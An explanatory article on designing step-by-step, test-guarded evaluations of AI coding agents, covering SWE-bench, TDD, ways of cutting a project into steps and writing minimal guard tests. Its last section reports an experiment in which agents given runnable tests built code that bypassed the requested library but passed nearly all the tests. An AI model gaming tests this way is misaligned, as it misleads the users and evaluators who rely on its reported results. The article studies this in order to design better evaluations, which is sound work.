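# Evaluating AI coding agents with small, test-guarded steps

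## What a test-guarded, step-by-step evaluation is

A test-guarded, step-by-step evaluation measures how well an AI system writes software. The evaluation's author divides one software project into a fixed sequence of requests, called steps. The AI system works through the steps in order, and after each one a few automated tests, called guard tests, determine whether the system passed that step. Most coding evaluations instead set a single task and grade the finished code once.

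The longer procedure is meant to diagnose failures, while a single grade shows only that a system failed. For example, a record of ten steps may show that the system succeeded six times, then failed when the seventh request asked it to reorganise the code rather than add a feature.

### Coding agents and their harnesses

This kind of evaluation tests coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop to complete a software task. The model itself only takes in and produces text. When its output requests an action, such as opening a file, a surrounding program called the harness performs the action and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

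*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a minimal agent called Ark whose central loop takes only 18 lines of Python. Its model can choose among five actions: list the files in a directory, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, or finish and return the proposed changes. The loop ends when the model finishes or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

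Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness", so any score measures the two together. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, in one harness and 79.8% in another. A failed step is therefore a failure of a particular model in a particular harness, and comparing two models means little unless the harness stays the same.

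### One issue, one patch, one verdict

A unit test is a short program that checks a small part of a larger one. It calls a function with a known input and compares the result with the expected answer. A test for a function that adds up expenses might supply 3, 4 and 5 and check that the answer is 12. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such checks as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but also brittle, because they can reject a valid solution whose form the test's author did not expect.

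Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known evaluation of this kind. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, and also changed the project's tests. Further checks left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the system under test receives the issue's text and the whole codebase from before the human developers' fix. It returns one patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

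To prepare the grading, Jimenez and colleagues ran the relevant tests twice, once on the old code and once after applying the developers' own fix. That fix serves as the reference solution, the working code that proves the task solvable. Comparing the two runs yields the two groups of tests on which most later benchmarks rely:

- A fail-to-pass test fails before the requested change and passes after it, so it checks the new behaviour.
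- A pass-to-pass test passes both before and after, so it checks that old behaviour survives. Breaking such behaviour is called a regression.

The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 older behaviours gets the same score as one that does nothing useful.

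Whether a test is fail-to-pass depends on the starting code as well as the test. The same test can be fail-to-pass at step four, where the agent adds the behaviour it checks, and pass-to-pass from step five onwards, where the agent must not break that behaviour. Tests are cumulative when the guard tests at each step include all the still-valid tests from earlier steps.

In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a top score of 80.9% on a human-checked subset of 500 tasks and explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers had audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Models could also reproduce some of the human fixes from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench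 Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken.

These faults come from how the tests are written and from using tasks taken from public sources, so splitting a project into steps does not fix them. If anything, a staged evaluation has more points where a bad test can do harm.

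### The test-driven development cycle

The step-by-step format takes its cycle from test-driven development (TDD), a way of programming decades older than coding agents. Kent Beck, the programmer most closely associated with TDD, describes the cycle in *Canon TDD*. The programmer first lists the situations in which the new behaviour should work, then turns exactly one of them into a runnable test. The test fails because the behaviour does not exist yet. The programmer changes the code until that test and all previous tests pass, tidies the code if needed, and returns to the list for the next test.

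Programmers call the failing state red, the passing state green, and the tidying refactoring. The red state is easy to skip, but it matters because, as Willison points out in *Red/green TDD*, a test that passes before the programmer writes any code doesn't exercise the new code. Evaluators take the same precaution with SWE-bench's fail-to-pass requirement.

Beck calls his part in the history a "rediscovery". He wrote a testing tool called SUnit in 1994 and demonstrated the method to a fellow programmer, Ward Cunningham, at a conference in Austin in October 1995. Martin (2014), in *The Cycles of TDD*, recalls sitting with Beck in 1999 and watching him work in tiny steps, writing roughly one line of a failing test and then the one line of code that made it pass.

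A step in an agent evaluation is much coarser than that, since a single request may take dozens of edits. The evaluation's author, rather than the agent, also writes the tests. Beck considers it a mistake to write all the tests before any of the code, because making the first one pass may overturn a decision on which the others rest. The evaluation's author cannot follow this advice, because every agent must face the same tests. All of them have to exist before the first agent starts work, and they have to remain fair whatever reasonable design an agent chose three steps earlier.

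The small increments and the growing safety net of tests do carry over. Ideally, each step has the smallest set of tests that fails before the work is done and passes once the code meets the stated requirement.

### Instruction, feedback and grading

Tests can serve three purposes in work with coding agents, and people often confuse them. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them as test-conditioned generation, execution-guided refinement and evaluation-only testing.

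Tests serve as instructions when the agent reads them before writing code. The score then partly measures how well the model infers a rule from examples, which is a separate skill from implementing the rule. Liang and colleagues report an experiment that kept the test inputs fixed but changed the expected outputs, so that the tests implied a different rule. The model Qwen3.6-27B always followed the rule when it was stated in words, but switched correctly in only 60.6% of cases when it had to infer the rule from the tests. The experiment covered just 20 families of tasks, and the uncertainty interval runs from 43% to 77%, but even the upper end is well below 100%.

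An agent can use tests as feedback by running them during the work, reading the error messages and revising its code. An evaluator can also use tests to grade the code after the agent has finished. SWE-bench uses its tests only for grading, and the model never sees them.

An early benchmark for whole libraries used the same tests for all three jobs. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) emptied the bodies of the public functions in 54 Python libraries and asked agents to rebuild them from a specification and the library's unit tests. Agents could read the tests and run them as often as they liked, and their score was the share of tests passed. On the 16 easier libraries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 17.8% of the tests with a first draft and 29.3% after revising in response to automatic code checks and test results, while the cost rose from $1.55 to $99.39. Those pass rates are out of date,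 but the gap between them still matters for benchmark design, because the same model gets a different score depending on whether it may use the grader as feedback. An agent that can read the tests can also write code that passes their particular examples without implementing the general rule behind them. Later benchmarks, including *Web-Bench* (2025), *FeatureArc* (2026) and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), give agents a sequence of requests on one project.

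Guard tests grade the agent's work and do not require the agent to practise TDD itself. They can be useful to an evaluator even if TDD does little for the agent, and the evidence that it helps is thin. In *TDD inside the agent loop*, a Thoughtworks technologist had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five batches of small programs, some under TDD instructions and some without. A stronger model, ranking the programs blind, usually placed those written without TDD slightly higher, and the TDD runs used several times as many tokens. The sample is tiny and the ranking reflects one model's preferences. Liang and colleagues cite a larger trial with similar results, using Qwen3-Coder-30B on 100 tasks. Telling the agent to use TDD left the share of resolved tasks at 31% and raised the rate at which it broke existing tests from 6.1% to 9.9%. When the agent was also told which tests a change could affect, that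 rate fell to 1.8%.

### What a sequence of verdicts adds

The main argument for the staged format is that it provides more information. A single pass-or-fail verdict on a project provides at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and less when the result is predictable. If 95% of attempts fail, each verdict provides only about 0.29 bits on average. Ten guarded steps produce ten verdicts, with 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure instead of two. The pattern may show where in the project the agent failed and on what kind of work.

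The number of patterns overstates the gain, because steps on the same code depend on one another. If an agent never gets data storage working at step two, that one problem may cause all its failures at steps three to ten.

Testing between steps can show when a behaviour stopped working. If a test passed after step three and failed after step six, the regression happened in step four, five or six, and rerunning the test after every step would show which one. An evaluator can instead grade only the finished project with many tests and look at which ones failed, as the Commit0 results allow, but this shows which behaviours are missing at the end, not whether they ever worked.

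Gorinova and colleagues complain that a run on a single task can take hours, yields little signal, and does not show developers what to fix. Dividing the work into steps partly addresses this because it can show where in the project a failure occurred. But the steps do not separate the parts of the agent, so they cannot by themselves show whether the model or the harness caused the failure.

The claim about kinds of work needs definitions. Take a small command-line program that records household expenses.

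Code organisation is how existing behaviour is divided among files, modules and functions. For example, an agent might be asked to split the program's one long file into separate files for input, storage and reports, with every command behaving exactly as before. This is refactoring, which *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) defines as restructuring existing code "without changing its external behavior". One task in that benchmark requires coordinated changes to 244 files of NASA flight software.

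Architecture construction means setting up a system's components and the interfaces between them, which later work depends on. Here the request might be to create a storage component that every other part of the program uses to save and load records, so that a database can later replace the text file.

Functionality expansion adds behaviour that a user of the program can observe, for instance a new command that prints total spending for each month.

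Some evidence suggests that agents will be better at one kind than another. *ProjDevBench* (2026) assesses system architecture design separately from functional correctness, and the six agents it evaluated handled basic functionality but struggled with complex system design. However, it grades whole repositories, so it cannot show at which request the agents began to struggle.

Tests do not measure the three kinds of work equally well. The monthly-totals command does not exist before its step, so a fail-to-pass test for it is easy to write. A correct reorganisation changes no behaviour, so ordinary behavioural tests pass before and after it, and they also pass if the agent leaves the code untouched. Liang and colleagues conclude that evaluations of refactoring need a structural check alongside the behavioural one. Architecture is difficult to test for a subtler reason. Beck observes that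 a programmer who writes a test is already deciding on the interface, that is, how other code will call the new behaviour. In a staged evaluation, the evaluation's author writes the tests, and by writing one that calls the storage component by name, the author settles part of the design that the step was supposed to measure.

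## Cutting a project into steps

Evaluation designers have to decide where each step ends before they write any guard tests. If the steps do not depend on one another, the evaluation is only a set of separate tasks that share a codebase. A failure in a step that covers too much is nearly as hard to explain as a failure of the whole project.

### From a project to an ordered list of requests

A suitable project must build and run the same way every time, and tests must be able to check its behaviour without touching the code inside. An invented example is a command-line program for keeping notes. The user types a command such as "add" or "list" and the program prints a result, which tests can check.

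After choosing the project, the author lists its behaviours: adding, listing, tagging, searching and exporting notes. The list should also include requests that change only the structure of the code, which are easy to forget because no user would ask for them.

The author then draws which items depend on which. Each item is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second item cannot work without the first. The arrows must not form a loop, or no item in the loop could come first. Programmers call such a drawing a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* uses one to arrange its groups of requirements. Any order that puts each item after everything it needs is valid. There are usually several, so the author can also mix the kinds of work. One valid order for the notes program has six steps:

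| Step | Request | Kind of work | Cannot work without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add notes and list them | Functionality | – |
| 2 | Move storage into its own module, with behaviour unchanged | Organisation | Step 1 |
| 3 | Put storage behind an interface with two back ends, a text file and a database | Architecture | Step 1 |
| 4 | Add tags and search, working with both back ends | Functionality | Steps 1 and 3 |
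| 5 | Separate command parsing from the rest of the program | Organisation | Step 1 |
| 6 | Export notes with their tags | Functionality | Steps 1 and 4 |

The last check is that each step needs earlier work, ideally the work of the step just before it. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that recovers steps from the histories of open-source projects, distinguishes strong and weak dependencies. A dependency is strong if leaving out the earlier step makes the later one fail to build or fail its tests, and weak if the later step still basically works. An author with a reference solution for every step can test the dependency between two consecutive steps by leaving out the first step's changes and running the second step's tests.

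In the notes program, tags and search depend strongly on the storage interface, because the request requires them to work with both back ends. Export depends strongly on tags but only weakly on the step just before it, which separates the command parsing from the rest of the code. A program can export notes without that separation. Similarly, an agent that ignored the request to move storage into its own module could still build the storage interface afterwards.

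Most organisation steps will have this weakness, because they add no new behaviour for later steps to rely on. A good reorganisation makes later changes easier, but a pass-or-fail test does not measure how easy a change was. Requiring strong dependencies between all neighbouring steps would probably rule out organisation steps. It is more reasonable to require that every later functionality or architecture step depends strongly on some earlier step, and that each organisation step rearranges code that a later step must edit. The notes program meets both conditions, since building the interface means editing the storage code and adding an export command means editing the parser.

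### Steps written by hand or taken from a course

Writing the steps by hand gives the author the most control. The author can, for example, put one organisation step before the architecture step and another after it. The sequence can also be new, so a model cannot have memorised its solution from a public repository.

This approach takes labour, and there is some risk that the requests are artificial. When Tencent's developers tried cutting one big request into stages before building *FeatureArc*, the stages behaved almost like independent tasks.

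Programming courses offer ready-made sequences of steps. CodeCrafters runs challenges in which learners build their own versions of software such as Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code. Each challenge is divided into stages, with one test case per stage. The company's guide for challenge authors recommends writing the instructions and tests in parallel, one stage at a time, and considering what a learner will need at each stage. It also recommends running the tests against a reference implementation, which for the Git challenge is the official Git program.

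A sequence of stages designed to teach people has a sensible order and adds a little new work at each one, and both are hard to produce automatically. But its designers had reason to make every stage achievable and explain it well, while an evaluation needs some stages that agents fail. Models have probably also been trained on a lot of code and discussion about familiar tools such as Git, so a Git clone would be easier for them to build than an unfamiliar program of the same size.

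CCBench, a benchmark built on CodeCrafters stages, gives the agent all the stages in one instruction, as *FeatureArc* points out. The agent can therefore read the last requirement before writing any code and design for it. The stages still show how far the agent got, but they no longer test how it handles an unexpected request.

### Steps recovered from a project's history

A project's history contains a sequence of changes that developers made for real reasons. Git stores this history as commits, each a saved set of changes. Developers periodically publish a release, a numbered version for users. An evaluation author could treat each release as a step, and the benchmark Multi-step SWE draws on release histories.

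Deng and colleagues consider releases too coarse, because one release can combine hundreds of commits that depend on each other. Single commits are often too fine. Many only correct a typo, while a few contain most of the work. Commits are also ordered only by time, so neighbouring commits may be unrelated, and a developer may commit a feature before a colleague has merged the component it logically requires.

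Their software, DeepCommit, therefore regroups commits into larger units called milestones. A language-model agent first picks seed commits, usually fewer than 20, that each begin a distinct line of development. Other agents gather related commits around each seed, looking for shared files, nearby dates and references to the same issue. DeepCommit infers most dependencies between commits from Git's record of which commit last changed each line, so a commit that edits another commit's lines is treated as depending on that commit. DeepCommit then splits very large milestones and merges very small ones.

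The new order may not work, since nobody ever applied the commits that way. DeepCommit tests it by replaying them. When a commit no longer fits the code, an agent adds the missing dependency or moves the commit to another milestone.

This process, followed by human review, produced 98 graded milestones from seven projects, with 109 dependencies between them. Three more milestones had no test that could show whether the work was done. Deng and colleagues kept these in the sequence so that the code and context would stay continuous, but did not score them. An author could treat an organisation step without a fail-to-pass test the same way, but would learn nothing directly from it.

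There is no single correct way to cut a project's history into steps. For one release of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, Deng and colleagues compared DeepCommit's 12 milestones with 14 drawn up by a human annotator. On the 201 commits that both had grouped, agreement was 0.538 on the Adjusted Rand Index, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. The annotator put 37 stability fixes together because they served the same purpose, while DeepCommit spread them over eight milestones according to the code they touched. The annotator rated 2 of 19 dependencies as strong, while DeepCommit rated 8 of 14 as strong. This is a single case, but it suggests that whether one step is judged to need another depends partly on who or what draws up the steps.

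Automatic selection also changes the mix of work. DeepCommit left out 172 of the 373 commits in the annotator's version, including 39% of the small, independent bug fixes, because it favours commits with strong links to other commits. This bias helps build a sequence of dependent steps. *FeatureArc* also selects connected work by following single features through a project's history, and its later stages share on average 54.3% of their changed files with earlier ones. The resulting sequences contain real development but omit much of the routine, disconnected maintenance.

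### Steps derived from existing tests

*SWE-Flow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a finished project and its unit tests and works out an order in which somebody could have built it, without needing the project's history.

Their software runs every test and tracks the call stack, the list of functions currently in progress. Whenever one of the project's own functions starts, the software records which function called it. It leaves out functions from outside libraries. This produces a runtime dependency graph for each test, with functions as points and an arrow from each caller to the function it calls. Zhang and colleagues prefer this to analysing the source code without running it, because such analysis often misses dependencies.

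The software turns these graphs into a schedule as follows:

1. It groups together tests that run the same functions.
2. It sorts the groups by how many functions they run, smallest first.
3. It goes through the groups in order. If a group runs functions that no earlier group has introduced, those functions become the work of a new step and the group's tests become its guard tests.
4. If a group introduces no new functions, its tests join the preceding step.

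Suppose the finished notes program has five tests, two of which cover listing. The schedule would look like this:

| Tests | Functions they run | Functions to write at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Load a notes file | load | load |
| List notes; list an empty file | load, list | list |
| Search notes | load, list, search | search |
| Add a note | load, make_id, save, add | make_id, save, add |

The order is valid because every function exists by the time a test runs it. It is also odd, because the agent writes search before the program can add a note, only because adding a note involves more functions. Neighbouring steps need not depend on each other either; adding a note doesn't use search. Liang and colleagues classify SWE-Flow as a data construction method and recommend examining the fidelity of its tasks. The order of requests is one obvious thing to check.

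The fourth rule can also place a test in the preceding step even though the test runs none of that step's new functions. In a project built up in this order, such a test would be pass-to-pass rather than fail-to-pass, so the author still has to run each test on the code from before and after the step.

To turn a scheduled step into a task, SWE-Flow removes the relevant functions from the finished project. If a test calls a function directly, SWE-Flow replaces the function's body with a description written by a language model. It deletes helper functions entirely, so the agent can choose how to organise that part of the solution. A language model also writes the instruction from the step's tests. The deleted code serves as the reference solution.

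Zhang and colleagues began with 150 popular Python projects and got all the unit tests to pass in 74. They made 16,061 training tasks from 62 of those projects and 2,020 benchmark tasks from the other 12, far more than any handwritten sequence contains. The method is less reliable for programs that run several processes or switch between unfinished operations, because the record of calls may be incomplete.

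Zhang and colleagues say the incremental steps allow a finer-grained evaluation of code organisation, architecture construction and functionality expansion, but the procedure gives little support for the first two. Every step adds a missing function, so the agent is never asked to rearrange working code. The finished project also fixes most of the architecture in advance. The published results compare projects and difficulty levels but do not separate the three kinds of work.

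### Steps derived from the remaining gap

An evaluation can also set each step while the agent is working. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes two commits from a project's history, one as the starting point and a later one as the target. The target's tests define the end point, but the steps toward it are not fixed in advance.

Each round begins with the target's tests that the current code fails. A language-model agent called the Architect reads these tests, looks for the causes in the source code and writes at most five urgent requirements. Its instructions are to put basic capabilities before the behaviour that relies on them, and to describe what the code should do but not how to do it. A second agent, the Programmer, then edits the code. Neither agent may run the tests; an external system runs them after each round. The process ends when every test passes or after 20 rounds.

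Chen and colleagues write the difference from an ordinary benchmark as a pair of formulas. Let *c*₀ be the starting code, *c*\* the target and *cᵢ* the code at round *i*. An ordinary benchmark derives a single requirement from the gap between *c*₀ and *c*\*. SWE-CI derives a new one in every round:

*rᵢ* = require(*cᵢ*, *c*\*)

*cᵢ*₊₁ = code(*rᵢ*, *cᵢ*)

The first line produces the request from the remaining gap, and the second produces the next version of the code. If the Programmer breaks something, the failing tests reappear in the gap and the Architect can ask for a repair.

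Chen and colleagues filtered GitHub's Python projects down to 4,923, then looked for stretches of history in which a project's external dependencies stayed the same, so that one software environment would work throughout. This gave 8,311 candidate pairs of commits, of which 1,458 had a working environment. In 137 of those, the tests ran on the starting code and at least five more of them passed on the target. The researchers kept the 100 pairs with the longest histories, which come from 68 projects and span an average of 233 days and 71 commits.

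Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking features that already worked. Only two models, both Claude Opus, did so on more than half.

The adaptive format prevents requests for work that the agent has already done. But without a fixed sequence, step results are not comparable across models, because round three may concern file handling for one model and error messages for another. By default the same model also plays both roles, so a failed round may be due to a poor request from the Architect or poor code from the Programmer. Using one Architect for every Programmer would make the cause of a failure clearer, though the requests would still vary with the code. The rounds also differ in difficulty, since most of the progress came in the first four and the difficult requirements were left for later. SWE-CI is therefore better suited to testing whether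 a system can reach a distant target than to identifying which kind of request it fails.

### How large a step should be

These methods produce steps of very different sizes. In the SWE-Flow benchmark, a step requires 1.1 to 5.3 new functions on average, depending on the project, and nearly always affects a single file. The average milestone in SWE-Milestone changes 570 lines across 27.4 files.

Instructions for very small steps reveal the design. In the notes program, the author could replace the request for a storage interface with three smaller ones: create a class called Store with methods named save and load, write a version for text files, and write a version for a database. An agent could pass all three without making any architectural decisions. SWE-Flow's one-function steps have the same limitation, since the agent often receives the function's name, location and description and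 only has to write the body.

Small steps can also be too easy to be informative. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, an open-source harness, on up to the first 50 steps of each project. On a cryptography library, where these steps averaged one function each, the agent passed 98%, so each pass-or-fail result provided only about 0.14 bits of information on average. On a library called transitions, with five functions per step, it passed 8%. Step size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the agent passed 58% on the template library Jinja, where the steps were nearly as large. Steps in transitions also relied on longer chains of function calls. The model dates from 2024, so a current one would presumably need larger steps to produce the same spread of results.

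If a step is too large, the cause of a failure is hard to locate. For example, if the author combined the storage interface with tags and search, a failed search test might mean that the database does not save tags, that the interface cannot request them, or that the search itself is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that merging consecutive steps creates harder tasks, and that merging all of them means building the whole project from scratch.

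Existing systems use rough rules to stay between these extremes. The agent that Zhao and colleagues built for Commit0 treats all the functions in a module as one unit of work. DeepCommit measures milestones in lines of code. It flags a milestone as too large if it is more than one standard deviation above the project's average, and as too small if it is more than one standard deviation below and also under 100 lines. Deng and colleagues aimed for a standard deviation smaller than the average and got one 0.96 times the average, so even their balanced milestones vary a great deal in size.

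Line counts are a poor guide to the size of an architectural step, because a ten-line interface can determine how hundreds of later lines fit together. For a handwritten sequence, it makes more sense to give each step one main decision for the agent to make. The author can adjust the cuts after trial runs with several agents. A step probably needs splitting if agents fail it and the test results do not narrow down the cause. If every agent passes with nearly identical code, the request may have dictated the solution, and the author can merge the step with a neighbouring one or remove detail from the request.

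## Writing and checking the minimal tests for each step

After settling the order of the steps, the author writes the guard tests for each one. The tests should fail on code that does not meet the step's request and pass on code that does, even if the author did not anticipate its design. No finite set of tests does this perfectly, but a minimal set comes close with as few checks as possible, because each extra check could reject a valid solution and is one more thing to look through when a step fails.

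### From one requirement to a few assertions

Minimal tests must fail before a step's work and pass after it, but this requirement alone allows some very weak tests. A test that only checks whether the notes program's search command runs without an error fails before step 4 and passes after it, even if the search never finds anything. The tests must therefore also fail on plausible wrong solutions.

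An author can get there with the following procedure:

1. State one requirement in a sentence that a user of the program could check.
2. List the likely ways of getting it wrong, starting with doing nothing.
3. Write assertions, which compare an actual result with an expected one, until every wrong solution on the list fails at least one of them.
4. Take out each assertion in turn. If the others still catch every wrong solution, leave it out.
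5. For each remaining assertion, find the words in the instruction that require it. If there are none, add them to the instruction or drop the assertion.
6. Make every check through a public interface, meaning the commands, functions or file formats that the instruction names.

The minimal test set for a step can be very small. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 sequences of 20 requests each. The median request has two fail-to-pass tests, although the developers' solution changes 73 lines. It also has 45 pass-to-pass tests, most of which an existing project already has. In a new project, the author has to build up this protection against regressions from the tests of earlier steps.

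### Tests for the notes program

The instruction for step 1 could say that `notes add TEXT` saves a note in the current folder and that `notes list` prints all saved notes, one per line, oldest first. One test is enough, written here for the Python testing tool pytest:

```python
import subprocess

def notes(folder, *words):
    result = subprocess.run(["notes", *words], cwd=folder,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
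    return result.stdout.splitlines()

def test_add_and_list(tmp_path):
    notes(tmp_path, "add", "buy milk")
    notes(tmp_path, "add", "call Ana")
    assert notes(tmp_path, "list") == ["buy milk", "call Ana"]
```

The first function runs the program as a user would and returns the lines it prints. Each call restarts the program, so a solution that keeps notes only in memory fails. Adding two notes catches a program that overwrites the first with the second. The test also checks the order because the instruction says "oldest first". Without those words, it would have to accept either order.

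By step 4 the program has two back ends, and the `NOTES_BACKEND` setting from step 3 determines which one it uses. The new instruction requires `notes add TEXT --tag TAG` to save a note with a tag, `notes search TAG` to print the notes with that tag, and both commands to work with either back end.

```python
import pytest

@pytest.mark.parametrize("backend", ["file", "database"])
def test_search_by_tag(tmp_path, monkeypatch, backend):
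    monkeypatch.setenv("NOTES_BACKEND", backend)
    notes(tmp_path, "add", "buy milk", "--tag", "home")
    notes(tmp_path, "add", "send report", "--tag", "work")
    assert notes(tmp_path, "search", "home") == ["buy milk"]
```

Pytest runs this test once per back end and reports the results separately, so the author can see whether only the database version is broken. The second note makes the test fail if a search prints everything. Neither note contains the word "home", so a program that searches the text instead of the tags also fails the test.

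This test misses one wrong solution. A program that ignores the setting and always uses the text file passes both runs. The tests for step 3 have to catch this, for instance by opening the database file. The instruction would then have to give that file's name and format.

A stricter test might import a class called `Store` from the agent's code and call its `find_by_tag` method. Every solution that uses other names would fail that test, even if it works correctly.

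### Tests that reject correct solutions

This fault is common in benchmarks that reuse developers' own tests. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three labelling each task. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. A serious objection from one developer was enough to exclude a task, so these figures probably overstate the problem. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

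One rejected task described scikit-learn ignoring an option called `copy`, but the test passed only if the code gave a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not see. In a good task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description included an expression that caused a crash, and the test checked that the same expression now gave the right result.

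Three reviewers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified but still missed many flawed tests. Before deciding in February 2026 to drop the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 of its tasks and found that 35.5% had tests enforcing implementation details that the task description didn't state. Another 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description never mentioned. For one task in the code checker Pylint, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A correct solution that gives the function a different name fails before any of its behaviour is tested.

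The recommended successor, SWE-Bench Pro, has the same fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space when the hidden test required two. OpenAI has not named another replacement and has called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers.

Developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, usually with the finished code in front of them. Researchers have tried two ways of keeping an evaluation's tests consistent with its instructions. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, takes both the tests and the instructions from an existing source, such as a language specification, a project's release notes or the recorded behaviour of an old program. Its tests use only the program's external interface, except for a few checks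 that inspect source code to enforce rules stated in the instructions.

Cuadron and Gupta had a language model write each instruction from the developers' tests. The model had to describe exactly the behaviour that the tests check and name every function that they call. This makes the tests fairer, but it also reveals part of the design.

### What weak tests cost

Tests can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent solves 60% of steps correctly, and the tests pass every correct solution but also 20% of the wrong ones. The apparent pass rate is then

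0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68

An error of eight percentage points that may be tolerable for one step compounds over a sequence. If six steps are independent, the agent appears to complete all of them 0.68⁶ = 9.9% of the time but actually does so only 0.60⁶ = 4.7% of the time. More than half of the apparently perfect runs therefore contain at least one wrong step. Steps on the same code are not independent, so the real figures would differ, but the error would still compound.

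The average pass rate can also look right when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. If the same tests also reject 10% of the correct solutions, the apparent rate is 54% + 8% = 62%, close to the true 60%. Yet 14% of the verdicts are wrong, because 6% of all steps have correct solutions that fail and 8% have wrong solutions that pass. Tests that reject no correct solutions and accept only 5% of the wrong ones also give 62%, but with only 2% of the verdicts wrong. The two sets of tests might rank agents equally well, but the first is much worse for finding out which steps an agent fails.

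Studies of SWE-bench suggest that lenient tests are a real problem. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks known to have too few, and found that 92 of the 584 patches that had previously passed, or 15.7%, were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests across the whole benchmark. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 19.8%, though some of those rejections may be mistakes. Both percentages are shares of the passing patches, whereas a false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong ones. The equivalent figure in the example above is 8 out of 68, or about 12%, so its false acceptance rate of 20% is not extreme.

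Sometimes tests miss a simple case. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task about how a curve-fitting function handles missing values. The test only uses data in which both variables have missing values, and a wrong patch passes it. The procedure above would probably have caught this, since any list of cases the code might get wrong should include missing values in only one variable.

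### Visible and hidden tests

An author also has to decide whether the agent may see the tests. Visible tests specify details that the instruction leaves open, such as the exact output format, but they also change what the evaluation measures.

*Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025) uses tests as the only description of what the model should build. Its benchmark, WebApp1K, consists of 1,000 small web applications, such as a page for adding comments to a blog post. For each application, the model receives one test in which the action succeeds, one in which it fails, and a request for code that passes both. Of the 19 models tested, the best (o1-preview) solved 95.2% of the tasks and the weakest (an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) solved 6.8%.

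Syntax errors caused few of the failures, appearing in only 172 of 160,000 solutions. Many solutions failed because a label or message did not match the text in the test, or because the code used the wrong version of the web framework. When Cui adjusted the tests to fit such details in the generated code, one Llama model's score rose from 10.3% to 79%. It was fair to fail these solutions because the model had been given the exact text. If the tests had been hidden and the instruction loosely worded, most of those failures would have been the evaluator's fault.

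When Cui combined pairs of tasks, showing the model four tests for two features, o1-preview's score fell to 65.2%. It should have been about 91% if success on one feature were independent of success on the other. In one case, o1-preview solved both tasks separately but left out one of the four required messages when they were combined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75%, close to the 78% that independence predicts, so the size of this effect depends on the model. These models are old now, but the result is a reason to keep the number of visible tests small.

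Visible tests also raise scores. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Coder-14B went from 24.3% to more than 50% when the prompt included the tests, even though the prompt said they were for evaluation. OpenCoder-8B scored 17.6% without tests, about 30% with some of them and nearly 38% with all of them. Telling the models not to use the tests made little difference.

#### An experiment with runnable tests

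The more serious risk is that the agent builds what the tests check instead of what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in the web framework Angular. They used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The library does nothing by itself, so the grader's 222 tests operated a small demonstration application that was supposed to use it.

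Each model was run three times in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests as often as they liked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the prompt for the other left out that warning.

| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Runs that bypassed the library |
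|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 6 |
| Runnable tests, with the warning | 222 in all runs | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Runnable tests, without the warning | 222 in all runs | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. When they had the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT run, never used them and built a real library that passed 161.

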